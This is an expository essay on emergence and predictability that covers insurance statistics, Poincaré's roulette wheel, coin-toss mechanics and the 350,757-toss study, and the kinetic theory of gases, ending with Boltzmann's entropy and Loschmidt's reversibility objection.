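# Emergence and the predictability of complex systems: how large-scale regularities survive small-scale chaos

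## Predicting details and understanding regularities

Scientists and philosophers use the word "emergence" for properties that a whole has and its parts lack, such as the shininess of a lump of gold or the wetness of water, which single atoms and molecules don't have. McKenzie (2025) gives both examples in *Emergence*, a survey of the idea across the sciences, and acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition. Part of the subject concerns systems that follow dependable large-scale laws even though no one has been able to predict what their parts will do.

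The manager of a life insurance company doesn't know which customers will die this year, but the company still makes money because the manager knows roughly how many will. If the company insures 100,000 people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of dying within the year, the expected number of deaths is 1,000. The actual number will typically differ from this by about 31 (the square root of 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3 per cent.

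In *Chance*, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré (1908) used the insurer to argue that "chance" is more than a name for what the manager does not know. Suppose that, after the customers have signed their policies, a very far-sighted doctor tells the manager how long each of them will live. The manager is no longer ignorant, but the dividends do not change. The regularity is therefore a fact about the customers rather than a result of the manager's ignorance, and it needs its own explanation.

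### Four kinds of knowledge

People who argue over whether a complex system is "predictable" often have different achievements in mind. One is predicting a particular event, such as the death of a given life insurance customer. Another is predicting a statistic or an average, such as the number of customers who die in a year. A third is explaining why that number hardly changes from year to year. A fourth is knowing how to intervene, for instance that the number would fall if fewer customers smoked.

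A person can easily have one of these without the others. Astronomers can predict eclipses to the minute but cannot stop them. In an example from Poincaré, anyone who balances a cone on its tip can explain why it will fall but still not know which way. An actuary could extend a table of past deaths by rule of thumb, without knowing why the figures are steady, and predict well until conditions changed. McKenzie gives the case of a programmer who controls a computer reliably by editing a line of code, without knowing the path of a single electron inside it.

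So even when nobody can predict individual events, it may still be possible to predict, explain or change their averages.

### Microstates, macrostates and closure

A microstate specifies the state of every part of a system. For a gas in classical physics, that means the position and velocity of every molecule. A macrostate describes the system by a few large-scale quantities, such as temperature and pressure, and a vast number of microstates correspond to each macrostate. Coarse-graining replaces the detailed description with a less detailed one, using a rule that groups many microstates together.

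Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, treats coarse-graining as a many-to-one map, with temperature as the standard example. This map averages the squared speeds of all the molecules, perhaps 10²³ of them, to give a single number. The relative fluctuation in that number is of the order of 1/√N for N molecules. It is about 10 per cent for 100 molecules and about three parts in a trillion for 10²³, which is too small to notice in everyday life.

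Most averages are useless for forecasting. A coarse-graining is useful if it has closure, meaning that the future values of its macroscopic variables can be computed from their current values, without the microstate. For example, the angle of a clock's pendulum is not a closed description, because a pendulum at the bottom of its swing could be moving left or right. Adding the speed and direction of the swing closes the description, so the pendulum's motion can be predicted without tracking the roughly 10²⁴ atoms in the bob.

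Let F be the coarse-graining rule, so that X = F(x) is the macrostate of the microstate x. One can let the parts follow their own laws for a time t and then apply F, or apply F first and then run a macroscopic law for the same time. The description is closed if both routes give the same macrostate for every starting x. In a closed description, two microstates that share a macrostate now must also share one later, however much their microscopic details differ. Real systems usually meet this condition only approximately, for nearly all microstates and within some range of conditions.

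Closure matters for control as well as prediction. McKenzie summarises work by Rosas and colleagues, who define one kind of closure for prediction, where knowing the small-scale details would not improve a large-scale forecast, and another for control, where one can steer the large scale without knowing the details. They showed that the two kinds are equivalent under their definitions. If that also holds for messier systems, large-scale variables that are good for prediction are also good for control. McKenzie is unsure how this relates to emergence in the sense of novelty. The doubt seems fair, because closure concerns which variables suffice, and a description can be closed without being surprising.

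### Chaos and the prediction horizon

A system with a closed description can still be impossible to forecast for long. The equations of fluid flow are closed, but many of their solutions are chaotic, which means they are deterministic but tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate of this growth, so an initial error δ becomes roughly δe^(λt) after time t.

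Suppose a forecaster can tolerate an error of size Δ. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when δe^(λT) = Δ, and taking logarithms gives

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

T grows only logarithmically as the starting error δ shrinks. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely replaces δ by δ/1,000 and increases T by (1/λ) ln 1,000, or about 6.9/λ, however precise the original measurement was. If λ is 1 per day, this adds about a week. The next thousandfold improvement, which will presumably cost much more, adds only one more week.

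Errors can also grow in proportion to time. Poincaré considered the minor planets, treating each as if it orbited at a steady average rate. An error of a thousandth of a second of arc in the daily motion adds up to one second in about three years, a degree in ten thousand years and a full circle in three or four million. Measuring the motion 1,000 times more precisely therefore makes the forecast last 1,000 times longer. The table compares a chaotic system with λ = 1 per day and a steadily drifting one, both starting with the same forecast horizon.

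| Initial error, as a share of the tolerated error | Chaotic system | Steady drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 4.6 days | 4.6 days |
| 1/100,000 (1,000 times more precise) | 11.5 days | about 12.6 years |
| 1/100,000,000 (a million times more precise) | 18.4 days | about 12,600 years |

The choice of Δ also matters. If the forecaster sets Δ to the size of the system's ordinary swings, T becomes the prediction horizon in the strict sense, the time after which a forecast of the detailed state is no better than a guess from long-run statistics, though that guess may still be good. Cook (2022), in *Lyapunov exponents*, describes chaotic systems as predictable deterministically in the short run and statistically in the long run, with the exponent measuring how quickly the first gives way to the second.

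The formula gives only a first estimate, because λ is a long-run average growth rate for infinitesimal errors, while real errors are finite. Vannitsem (2017), in *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions*, reviewed models of the atmosphere and found that finite errors generally grow in a complicated way, far from the growth expected from the Lyapunov exponents.

### Laplace, Poincaré and Anderson

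In *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic statement of the idea that only ignorance keeps us from a complete forecast. He imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and that can do the calculations needed to predict from them. To this intelligence, nothing would be uncertain, and the past and the future would be equally present. Laplace thought that astronomy gave a feeble idea of such an intelligence, but that the human mind would always stay infinitely far from it. Still, he held that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and that the only difference between them comes from our ignorance.

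Poincaré accepted determinism but pointed out that even someone who knew all the laws would know the starting state only approximately. Often a small error at the start leads to only a small error at the end. In other cases, he wrote, "a very small cause which escapes our notice determines a considerable effect", and prediction fails. He thought this was true of the weather, where a difference of a tenth of a degree at one point could make a cyclone strike a different district.

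His treatment of gas molecules already involves exponential growth. If one collision multiplies a small deviation by a large number A, then n collisions multiply it by Aⁿ. If A is 100, for example, ten collisions multiply the deviation by 10²⁰, and a molecule has a great many collisions every second. So the molecule and the planet may be equally lawful, as Laplace thought, but modest measurements let us predict the planet's motion far ahead and the molecule's hardly at all.

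In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson considered whether someone who knows the laws of the parts thereby understands the whole, a separate question that neither man's argument addresses. People have quoted the title ever since for views he did not hold. Anderson began from reductionism, "which I fully accept". Ordinary matter, including living matter, obeys electrodynamics and quantum theory, and he proposed no extra forces for large objects. He rejected a further step he called constructionism, the belief that someone who can reduce everything to simple laws can also start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. He argued that this reconstruction fails because of scale and complexity. Chemistry obeys the laws of physics without being applied physics, and each level needs its own concepts and generalisations, which take as much inspiration to find as those of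 the level below.

Anderson illustrates his argument with the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogens at the base. Quantum mechanics treats the pyramid and its mirror image alike, so a truly unchanging state of the molecule must be an equal mixture of both. The effect is observable in ammonia, where the nitrogen tunnels through the triangle of hydrogens and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had observed a measurable rate for phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms made by a living organism never inverts. The same laws govern all these molecules, but somewhere along the series a chemist has to stop thinking about mixtures and treat the molecule's handedness as a fixed property, and the basic equations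 don't specify where.

Anderson's best evidence for the claim that nobody can reconstruct the whole from fundamental laws is superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold metals. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed about 30 years before they explained it. McKenzie adds that the theory drew on what experimenters had already found, so it was more a "post-diction" than a prediction. Theorists did predict Bose–Einstein condensation in dilute gases (a state in which many atoms share one quantum state) and topological insulators (materials that conduct only at their surface). But according to McKenzie, every success of this kind started from a simplified model, and none from the full equations for a particular chemical compound. Anderson therefore seems right about what scientists can usually do. The difficulty of reconstructing the whole is not evidence that large-scale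 behaviour fails to follow from the laws, and Anderson, who called such synthesis "all but impossible", did not say that it was.

### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence, which Anderson's readers tend to confuse. Weak emergence is large-scale behaviour that follows from the parts but that people in practice find only by simulation, observation or a new description (the philosopher Mark Bedau includes simulation in his definition). Strong emergence is large-scale behaviour that would not follow even in principle from complete knowledge of the parts. Physicalism, the thesis that fundamental physical facts determine all the others, is compatible only with weak emergence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* uses this difference to distinguish the two.

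Weak emergence is the modest option, and it has a well-known difficulty. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that it makes large-scale causes redundant. Kim had minds chiefly in view, but a pot with a rattling lid will do. Somebody who thinks that steam pressure is weakly emergent accepts five things:

- The state of the molecules fixes the pressure.
- Pressure is real.
- Pressure has effects, such as lifting the lid.
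- Pressure is distinct from the molecular state beneath it.
- Every small-scale physical effect has a sufficient small-scale physical cause.

(Philosophers call the last of these the causal closure of the physical. It is a claim about causes, and a different idea from the closure of a macroscopic description.)

When the lid rises, the molecules it is made of move, and the impacts of the steam molecules are enough to move them. Yet the pressure also lifts the lid, and the pressure is supposed to be distinct from those impacts. The lid's rising therefore has two complete causes, like a target that two people hit with rocks at the same instant. That could happen once, but Kim found it unbelievable that it should happen every time anything large has an effect, and he concluded that the large-scale property is not distinct after all.

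A standard reply is that the two causes do not compete. In the philosopher Jessica Wilson's version, a large-scale property has some of the causal powers of the small-scale state beneath it and no others, so only one power is at work when the lid rises. In Stephen Yablo's version, the pressure is the cause that made the difference, because the lid would still have risen if the molecules had been arranged differently at the same pressure, but not if the pressure had been lower. The exact molecular arrangement was enough to lift the lid, but most of its detail was irrelevant apart from the pressure it produced.

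Kim's side can answer that this concedes nearly everything, since pressure now contributes no power that the molecules lacked. That may be right, but it makes very little difference to prediction. Both sides expect the lid to rise at the same moment, and both would tell the cook to turn down the heat.

Most versions of strong emergence, by contrast, imply that some events can't be accounted for by the laws of the parts. C. D. Broad gave the view its most developed early form in 1925, but it began to lose support soon afterwards, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry eroded the boundaries between levels. If complex arrangements had fundamental powers of their own, physicists might expect to find signs of an unrecognised interaction, much as they once found signs of the weak nuclear force. Brian McLaughlin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, wrote in 1992 that there was "not a scintilla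 of evidence" for such powers. Defenders of strong emergence dispute this, most often citing the conscious mind.

Coins, gases, flames, turbulent fluids, weather and magnets provide no evidence that large-scale behavior needs laws beyond those governing the parts. Unpredictability isn't evidence for such laws, because deterministic laws alone can produce it, as the horizon formula shows. A missing derivation is weak evidence too. Superconductivity lacked one for decades, and was then explained using laws physicists already had. In cellular automata (grids of cells that a computer updates by a fixed rule) and artificial neural networks, people wrote the complete rule for the parts and the computer only carries it out. Whatever appears on the large scale must therefore follow from that rule, even if it takes a long time to see how.

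### Four questions for any case

Saying that a system shows weak emergence therefore explains very little about it, since a gas and a neural network both show it. More specific questions are worth asking about each system: what is unpredictable and how far ahead, what is regular, what makes it regular, and where the regularity breaks down.

An insurer can predict roughly how many customers will die, but not which ones. The total is regular because the deaths are numerous and nearly independent, so departures from the expected number mostly cancel. This explanation also implies when the regularity will fail, which gives a way to test it. An epidemic or an earthquake kills many customers through one common cause, so the departures no longer cancel and the figure of 31 is useless. An actuary who had only the table of past deaths would have no reason to expect this.

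## The coin toss and the roulette wheel

The insurer's calculation assumed a 1 per cent chance of dying. Gambling devices are the simplest place to see where a number like that can come from. A spun wheel obeys ordinary mechanics, but where it stops depends so sensitively on the push that no player can predict the colour. This same sensitivity is why red comes up about half the time.

### Poincaré's wheel

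In *Calcul des probabilités* (1912), Poincaré considered a wheel with a great many equal sectors, alternately red and black. Someone spins it fast, and a fixed pointer marks the sector where it stops. A slightly harder push would turn the wheel one sector further and change the colour. The possible starting speeds therefore fall into thin bands that lead alternately to red and to black. If friction slows the wheel at a constant rate, the angle it turns through is proportional to the square of its starting speed, so doubling the speed halves the width of the bands.

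A small error in the wheel's starting speed causes only a roughly proportional error in its final angle, so the wheel isn't chaotic. But the sectors are so narrow that even this error makes the outcome unpredictable.

Now let f(θ) be the probability density of the total angle θ, meaning the curve whose area over any range of angles is the probability that the wheel stops in that range. Suppose that f covers angles from 0 to A, that its slope is nowhere steeper than M, and that each sector has width ε. Poincaré compared each red sector with the black one beside it:

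1. The two sectors together span 2ε, so the height of f changes by at most 2Mε across them.
2. Each sector is ε wide, so the areas above them differ by at most 2Mε².
3. There are A/(2ε) such pairs, so the total red area and the total black area differ by at most MAε.

The two areas add up to 1, so each is within half of that difference from one half:

|P(red) − ½| ≤ MAε/2.

For example, take a wheel with 100 sectors and measure angles in whole turns, so that ε = 0.01. Suppose a player's spins last between 0 and 10 turns, with a probability density that peaks at 5 turns and falls in a straight line to zero on either side. The area of this triangle must be 1, so its peak is 0.2 and its slope is 0.2/5 = 0.04. The bound is 0.04 × 10 × 0.01/2 = 0.002, which puts the probability of red between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent. This bound assumes the worst case, in which the same colour is more likely in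 every pair of sectors. In this example the probability is exactly 50 per cent, because the colour that is more likely where the curve rises is less likely by the same amount where it falls.

For any symmetrical triangle of total width W, the bound simplifies to 2ε/W, so it depends on the width of a sector relative to the spread of the spins. A machine that always spun the wheel to within a hundredth of a turn of the same angle would have W = 0.02 and a bound of 1, which rules nothing out. If that angle lay in the middle of a red sector, red would come up 75 per cent of the time.

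### Hopf's generalisation and Keller's coin

In the 1930s, the mathematician Eberhard Hopf developed Poincaré's idea into what is now called the method of arbitrary functions, where f is the arbitrary function. *Probability, geometry, and dynamics in the toss of a thick coin* (Yong and Mahadevan, 2010) describes Hopf as among the first to show how physical laws turn a spread of starting states into a spread of outcomes, particularly in cases that symmetry alone cannot settle.

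In general, one divides the starting states into small neighbourhoods and asks what fraction of each leads to a given outcome. Suppose the fraction is r in every neighbourhood. If the density is nearly constant within each one, the outcome receives a share r of each neighbourhood's probability, and

P(outcome) ≈ r·w₁ + r·w₂ + r·w₃ + … = r,

because the neighbourhoods' probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. The w's change from one player to another, but they drop out of the answer. Nor does r have to be one half. If the red sectors were twice as wide as the black ones, every player would get red about two-thirds of the time.

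In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller applied this reasoning to a coin of zero thickness that spins about a horizontal diameter and lands without bouncing. If someone throws it heads up with upward speed u and spin rate ω, it returns to its starting height after time 2u/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. By then it has turned through an angle of 2uω/g, and it lands heads if that angle is within a quarter turn of a whole number of turns. On a graph of ω against u, the borders between heads and tails are hyperbolas, which crowd together as the speed and spin increase. Yong and Mahadevan explain that Keller's coin becomes exactly fair only in the limit of infinite speed and spin.

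In an ordinary toss, the ranges of starting conditions that give heads or tails are already narrow. A coin that spins at 40 turns a second for half a second makes 20 turns and lands the same way up as it started, but 2.5 per cent more spin adds half a turn, so it lands the other way up.

### Why a wobbling coin favours its starting side

People rarely toss a coin perfectly end over end. In 2007, Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery analysed the more common wobbling toss and predicted that a coin caught in the hand will land on its starting side slightly more than half the time.

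An imaginary arrow sticking straight out of the face that starts on top shows which way the coin is facing. During the flight, the coin's angular momentum points in a fixed direction, and the arrow circles around that direction at a constant angle ψ. In a perfect end-over-end toss, ψ is 90°, and the arrow swings from straight up to straight down and back, spending half its time above the horizontal. If the coin spins flat, like a pizza, ψ is 0° and the arrow always points up. Most tosses mix the two motions. The arrow then follows a tilted circle that passes through straight up but never reaches straight down, so it spends more than half of each circuit above the horizontal.

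The height of the arrow's tip is cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos θ, where θ is its position on the circle. After a vigorous toss, every θ is about equally likely at the moment of the catch. For ψ between 45° and 90°, Yong and Mahadevan's formulas then give, for a very thin coin,

P(same side) = arccos(−cot²ψ)/π.

The chance that a coin lands the same way up as it started depends on the angle between its angular momentum and the line perpendicular to its face. The chance is 50 per cent at 90°, 51 per cent at 80° and about 61 per cent at 60°. Below 45° the coin never turns over. Diaconis and his colleagues measured this angle in real tosses, using ribbons attached to coins and high-speed video, and predicted a chance of about 51 per cent.

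The statistician Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who later helped test the prediction, wrote in *Why Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Side They Started*, a post on Bayesian Spectacles, that the effect had puzzled him because a coin has no memory of its starting side. The effect doesn't require memory, because every circuit follows the same tilted circle.

A symmetry argument can be much further off for a coin thick enough to land on its edge. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly worked out in his head that heads, tails and edge are equally likely when the coin's thickness is about 0.35 of its diameter. This is correct if every orientation in space is equally likely, but conservation of angular momentum confines a tossed coin to a single circle of orientations. For a vigorous end-over-end toss, Yong and Mahadevan calculated a ratio of about 0.58, and their tossing experiments qualitatively supported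 the theory. So having no reason to favour one outcome over another isn't enough to fix the odds, which also depend on the mechanics of the toss.

### The test with 350,757 tosses

A bias of 1 per cent is hard to detect, and most of the famous long runs of tosses could not have revealed it. The statistician Karl Pearson tossed a coin 24,000 times in the nineteenth century and got 12,012 tails, but there is no record of which side was up at the start of each toss.

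*Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reported 350,757 tosses by 48 people using 44 kinds of coin. Five students made about 15,000 tosses or more each, 35 people joined coin-tossing marathons of up to 12 hours, and others answered a call on Twitter. Participants filmed their tosses and worked in runs of 100. They chose the first starting side at random, caught the coin in the hand and began the next toss from the side that had landed up.

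The coin landed on its starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 50.6 to 50.9. If the tosses were fair, the count would typically differ from half the total by about 296, but it exceeded half by 2,700, about nine times as much. Heads came up 50.0 per cent of the time, because the bias favours heads on tosses that start heads up and tails on the rest. By the team's estimate, someone who bet a dollar on the starting side in each of 1,000 tosses would gain about 19 dollars on average. A player making comparable bets at single-zero roulette would lose about 27 dollars.

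Individual rates ran from 48.7 to 60.1 per cent. Some of this spread is luck, since a person's rate over 2,000 fair tosses will typically be off by about 1.1 percentage points. After allowing for luck, Bartoš and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 1.6 points between people. Without the four people whose rates were above 53 per cent, the overall figure fell to 50.6 per cent. The rate also fell with practice, from about 51.5 per cent at the start to close to 50 per cent after perhaps 10,000 tosses. If the tosser's hand causes the wobble, people should differ, and practice may steady the hand. But the videos were too poor to measure the wobble, so nobody has yet shown that people whose coins wobble more are more biased.

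The tossers also knew what the study was testing, which is a more awkward problem because people can influence a coin when they try. The web page *Nazis, oto-laryngologists, the King of Belgium and dinosaurs* describes a 2009 experiment in which thirteen ear, nose and throat doctors each tried to toss as many heads as possible in 300 attempts. All thirteen got more heads than tails, with totals from 160 to 203. Bartoš and colleagues thought manipulation unlikely in their study, and they found nothing suspicious when they audited the videos. The decline with practice is also evidence against manipulation, since a cheat should have improved with practice. A study that hid its purpose from the tossers would be more convincing.

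### Strevens on molecules and rabbits

In *Bigger than Chaos* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens used the mathematics of the wheel to explain why many complex systems, from gases to ecosystems, behave simply on the large scale. His central idea is microconstancy. A device is microconstant for an outcome if every small range of starting conditions contains the same proportion of conditions that produce that outcome. Strevens calls this proportion the strike ratio, according to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his later book *Tychomancy*. It is the r in the calculation above, and for red on Poincaré's wheel it is one half.

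Strevens extends the argument from wheels to animals by considering one member of the population at a time. For example, how likely is a fox to eat a particular rabbit this month, given the numbers of rabbits and foxes? Whether the rabbit is eaten depends on tiny details, such as which way it turned when it left its burrow. Strevens proposes that these details work like the push on the wheel. Slightly different positions lead to capture or escape, and the proportion that lead to capture is about the same in every small range of positions. The probability of being eaten then depends on the numbers of foxes and rabbits, and hardly at all on their exact starting positions. Collisions play the same part in a gas, where a small difference in how two molecules meet sends them off in very different directions.

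If the rabbits' fates are also nearly independent, the number eaten will be close to its expected value, as with the insurer's customers. That number then follows from the current populations alone, so the description has approximate closure. The sensitivity of each rabbit's fate to small details helps, because if a rabbit's chances changed only gradually across a field, an ecologist would need to know how the rabbits were spread over it.

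This argument is much less secure than the one about the wheel. Poincaré's bands follow from the wheel's mechanics, but nobody can write down the equation for a rabbit's path from its burrow to its death. It is also doubtful that the rabbits' deaths are independent, since a fox that has just eaten one rabbit is less likely to chase the next. Strevens acknowledges in *How Are the Sciences of Complex Systems Possible?* that this kind of probabilistic analysis gets its power from an assumption that appears to be false of strongly interacting systems, even though statistical physics and population genetics both depend on the method. His account is therefore best read as a promising explanation whose premises need checking for each system.

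### Does the method put probability in by hand?

If a player's speeds happened to fall only in the red bands, red would come up every time, and this would be consistent with the laws of mechanics. The method excludes this case by assuming that f is smooth, which is itself an assumption about probabilities. Critics can fairly say that the method turns one probability into another without explaining where the first came from. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in notes on *Bigger than Chaos*, complains that Strevens never says what the distribution over starting states represents.

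Poincaré conceded part of this. He wrote that someone who knew nothing about f could calculate nothing, but that it was enough to know that its slope was limited. This is still an assumption, but it is vague enough to fit strong and weak players alike, and it leads to a precise answer.

One way to defend the assumption that f is smooth is to treat f as a record of how often people spin at each speed. Schwarz, in *Microequiprobability*, notes that a reasonably smooth distribution of frequencies gives near-equal frequencies of red and black, just as a smooth distribution of probabilities gives near-equal probabilities. An experimenter can then measure the smoothness. But a record of 500 spins is 500 separate points, which have no slope until someone draws a curve through them. The record also covers only spins that took place, while a probability should also apply to spins that didn't. Strevens,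 in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, argues that the arbitrary functions are of little philosophical use. He replaces them with facts about frequencies and tries to keep the implications for spins that nobody made.

Other philosophers take f to express what a reasonable person would believe about the speed of the spin. Poincaré's far-sighted doctor is a problem for this view, because learning the speed of every spin would change that person's beliefs but not how often red came up. Explaining the smoothness by earlier causes, such as small variations in the player's muscles, does not help much, because the explanation would then need a smooth distribution of those causes. De Canson, in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, distinguishes three senses of objective probability and argues that the method cannot show that a system's dynamics make its probabilities objective in any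 of them.

The objection seems right against anyone who hopes to derive probabilities from mechanics alone. It is weaker against the explanation of why coins and wheels behave as they do, because that explanation treats the smoothness of f as a factual claim about human hands, which could be false. The claim does not hold for a sufficiently precise machine. According to Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004), Diaconis had Harvard engineers build a mechanical coin flipper and found that a coin launched in exactly the same way landed in exactly the same way.

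## A gas in a box

An error in the push affects a roulette wheel only once, but a gas molecule collides billions of times a second, and each collision magnifies the error from the one before. Nobody could forecast one molecule's path for even a millionth of a second, yet the pressure in a sealed litre of air at a steady temperature varies by only about one part in a hundred billion.

### How quickly the details are lost

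Suppose that the molecules in air are tiny hard balls with a radius r of about 0.2 nanometres. At room temperature and ordinary pressure, a molecule travels a distance ℓ of about 70 nanometres between collisions, which takes about 0.15 nanoseconds. If a forecaster has its direction wrong by a small angle δ, the error grows as follows:

1. When the molecule reaches the next one, it is off course by a distance ℓδ.
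2. It therefore hits the other molecule at a slightly different point. The centres of the two balls are 2r apart when they touch, so the line between them tilts by about ℓδ/2r.
3. The molecule rebounds as light does from a mirror, and tilting a mirror turns the reflected ray through twice the angle. The new error in direction is about ℓδ/r.

Each collision multiplies the error by ℓ/r, or about 350. Ten collisions take 1.5 nanoseconds and multiply the error by 350¹⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁵. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore about 39 per nanosecond. By the horizon formula, measuring the starting directions 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by less than 0.2 nanoseconds, roughly the time between collisions.

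When errors grow this fast, even very distant causes matter. In 1914 the mathematician Émile Borel considered the effect of moving a gram of matter by a centimetre on a star as far away as Sirius. The change in gravity would take almost nine years to reach Earth, but would then quickly alter the path of every molecule in a gas here. In 1978 the physicist Michael Berry extended the argument to the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe.

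A rough calculation needs only the difference in pull between one molecule and the next, because a uniform pull moves the box and its contents together. For a mass M at a distance R, this difference deflects a molecule between collisions by about GMτ²/R³ radians, where G is the gravitational constant and τ is the time between collisions. For an electron ten billion light years away, the deflection is about 10⁻¹³⁸ radians. If every collision multiplies this by 350, the error reaches one radian after about 55 collisions, or 8 nanoseconds. The same calculation gives about 40 collisions for Borel's gram.

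These estimates treat molecules as classical balls. Quantum mechanics further shortens the time over which their paths can be predicted. The uncertainty principle implies that after one flight between collisions, a nitrogen molecule's position is uncertain by at least 0.6 nanometres, which is more than the molecule's width. A real molecule's path is therefore unpredictable after a collision or two, even without the influence of distant stars.

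### Why the pressure is steady

Freiberger (2016) notes in *Chaos from order* that not every chaotic process has predictable averages, so the predictable averages of a gas still need an explanation.

Take N molecules, each of mass m, in a cubical box of side L and volume V. A molecule that moves towards the right-hand wall at speed vₓ bounces back at the same speed, so it gives the wall a momentum of 2mvₓ. It must then travel a distance 2L before it hits that wall again, which means it hits vₓ/2L times a second. Its average force on the wall is the product of the two, mvₓ²/L. Adding up all N molecules and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives the pressure:

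P = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/V,

where the angle brackets mean an average over the molecules. No direction is special, so ⟨vₓ²⟩ is a third of ⟨v²⟩. The temperature T is proportional to the average kinetic energy of this motion, with ½m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2)kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Substituting this gives the ideal gas law, PV = NkT.

Real molecules rarely cross the box without hitting another molecule. But a collision only transfers momentum between molecules, so in a thin gas it does not change the average rate at which momentum reaches the wall.

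The pressure therefore depends on the molecules only through one average, and the law of large numbers explains why that average is steady. Let each molecule's contribution have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean of the total is Nμ. If the contributions are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is √N·σ. The relative fluctuation is

√N·σ/(Nμ) = (σ/μ)/√N.

For vₓ² in a gas at a fixed temperature, σ/μ is √2, so the relative fluctuation of the average over N molecules is √(2/N). A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules.

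| Cube of air | Number of molecules | Typical fluctuation in pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nanometres wide | 25 | 28 per cent |
| 1 micrometre wide | 25 million | 0.03 per cent |
| 1 millimetre wide | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ | 9 parts in a billion |
| 10 centimetres wide (1 litre) | 2.5 × 10²² | 9 parts in a trillion |

A real gauge responds to separate impacts, which adds some noise. But about 3 × 10²⁰ molecules hit each square centimetre of the gauge in a thousandth of a second, so a reading averaged over that time still varies by less than one part in ten billion.

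The regularity fails in very small volumes, as the first row shows. A speck of dust jitters in still air because the impacts on its two sides do not quite balance. The regularity also fails when the molecules stop being independent. If every pair of contributions has a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their average never falls below σ√ρ, however many molecules there are. A correlation of one in 10,000 would leave fluctuations of 1 per cent of σ. Ordinary conversation makes neighbouring molecules move together, which changes the pressure by about two parts in ten million, over 20,000 times the random fluctuation in a litre.

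The averages are also enough to control the gas. McKenzie describes a gas in an insulated cylinder with a piston. Slowly pushing the piston in raises the average kinetic energy of the molecules, because they bounce off the advancing piston faster than they arrived, as a ball does off a moving bat. Reducing the volume of air at 20°C by 10 per cent in this way warms it by about 13°C. An engineer can calculate the warming from the starting temperature and the two volumes, without knowing where any molecule is.

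### Boltzmann's counting argument

The 1/√N rule shows that a gas already in equilibrium has a steady pressure, but it doesn't explain why a gas reaches equilibrium. If someone removes a partition that confines the air to the left half of a box, the air fills the whole box within a fraction of a second and never goes back. In 1877 the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained this by counting microstates.

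There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to assign 100 molecules to the left and right halves of the box. Only one of these arrangements puts all the molecules on the left, while about 10²⁹ put exactly 50 on each side. About 96 per cent of all the arrangements put between 40 and 60 molecules on the left. For N molecules, the share of arrangements in which the left half holds more than a fraction ½ + ε of them is at most e^(−2Nε²). For the litre of air and an excess of one molecule in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), the share is less than one in 10 to the power of 20 billion.

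Boltzmann defined the entropy of a macrostate as

S = k ln W,

where W is the number of its microstates. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so W is really a volume in the space of all possible microstates. Opening the partition doubles the space available to each molecule and so multiplies W by 2ᴺ. The entropy rises by Nk ln 2, which is about 0.24 joules per kelvin for the litre of air.

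A gas that starts in the left half of the box is in one of a tiny fraction of the microstates now available to it, and almost every path out of that region leads to microstates in which the gas is evenly spread. Boltzmann therefore explained the spreading by arguing that nearly all the microstates of the starting macrostate lead to it, which philosophers call typicality. This is why the experimenter can predict that the gas will spread without knowing which microstate it started in.

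This argument depends on how we define "nearly all", and it faces much the same objection as the smooth curve for the roulette wheel. Volume is a natural choice because the laws of motion preserve it. A set of microstates may change shape enormously over time, but its volume stays the same (Liouville's theorem). This makes volume a consistent measure, but it is a further fact about the world that experimenters prepare gases whose microstates are typical by that measure.

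A large volume of equilibrium microstates also doesn't ensure that the gas will reach them. For example, if every molecule moved back and forth along its own line at right angles to the walls and never collided with another, the directions of motion would never even out. So the argument must consider how the molecules move as well as count microstates.

### Loschmidt, Zermelo and the past

In 1872, five years before he published the counting argument, Boltzmann tried to prove that entropy increases. He derived an equation for how the distribution of molecules in a gas changes, and showed that entropy can never fall under this equation. Josef Loschmidt replied in 1876 that the laws of mechanics work equally well backwards. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most famous criticism of Boltzmann's theory. If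 a gas spreads from half of a box into the whole of it and every velocity is then reversed, each collision will happen in reverse and the gas will return to the half it came from. The reversed motion obeys Newton's laws but its entropy falls, so Newton's laws alone can't imply that entropy always rises.

Loschmidt was right about this. Boltzmann's derivation had also assumed that two molecules about to collide have independent velocities. In the reversed gas, the molecules about to collide are ones that had just collided in the original motion, so their velocities are precisely related and the assumption is false.

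The counting argument explains why nobody sees such reversals. The microstates that will shortly bring all the gas back into the left half are those in which it recently left that half, with every velocity reversed. Reversal and motion both preserve phase-space volume, so these microstates occupy only about one part in 2ᴺ of the total. A tiny error would also spoil the reversal. Undoing a millionth of a second of motion means running nearly 7,000 collisions per molecule backwards. Each collision multiplies an error by 350, so an initial error of one part in 10¹⁷'⁰⁰⁰ would be enough.

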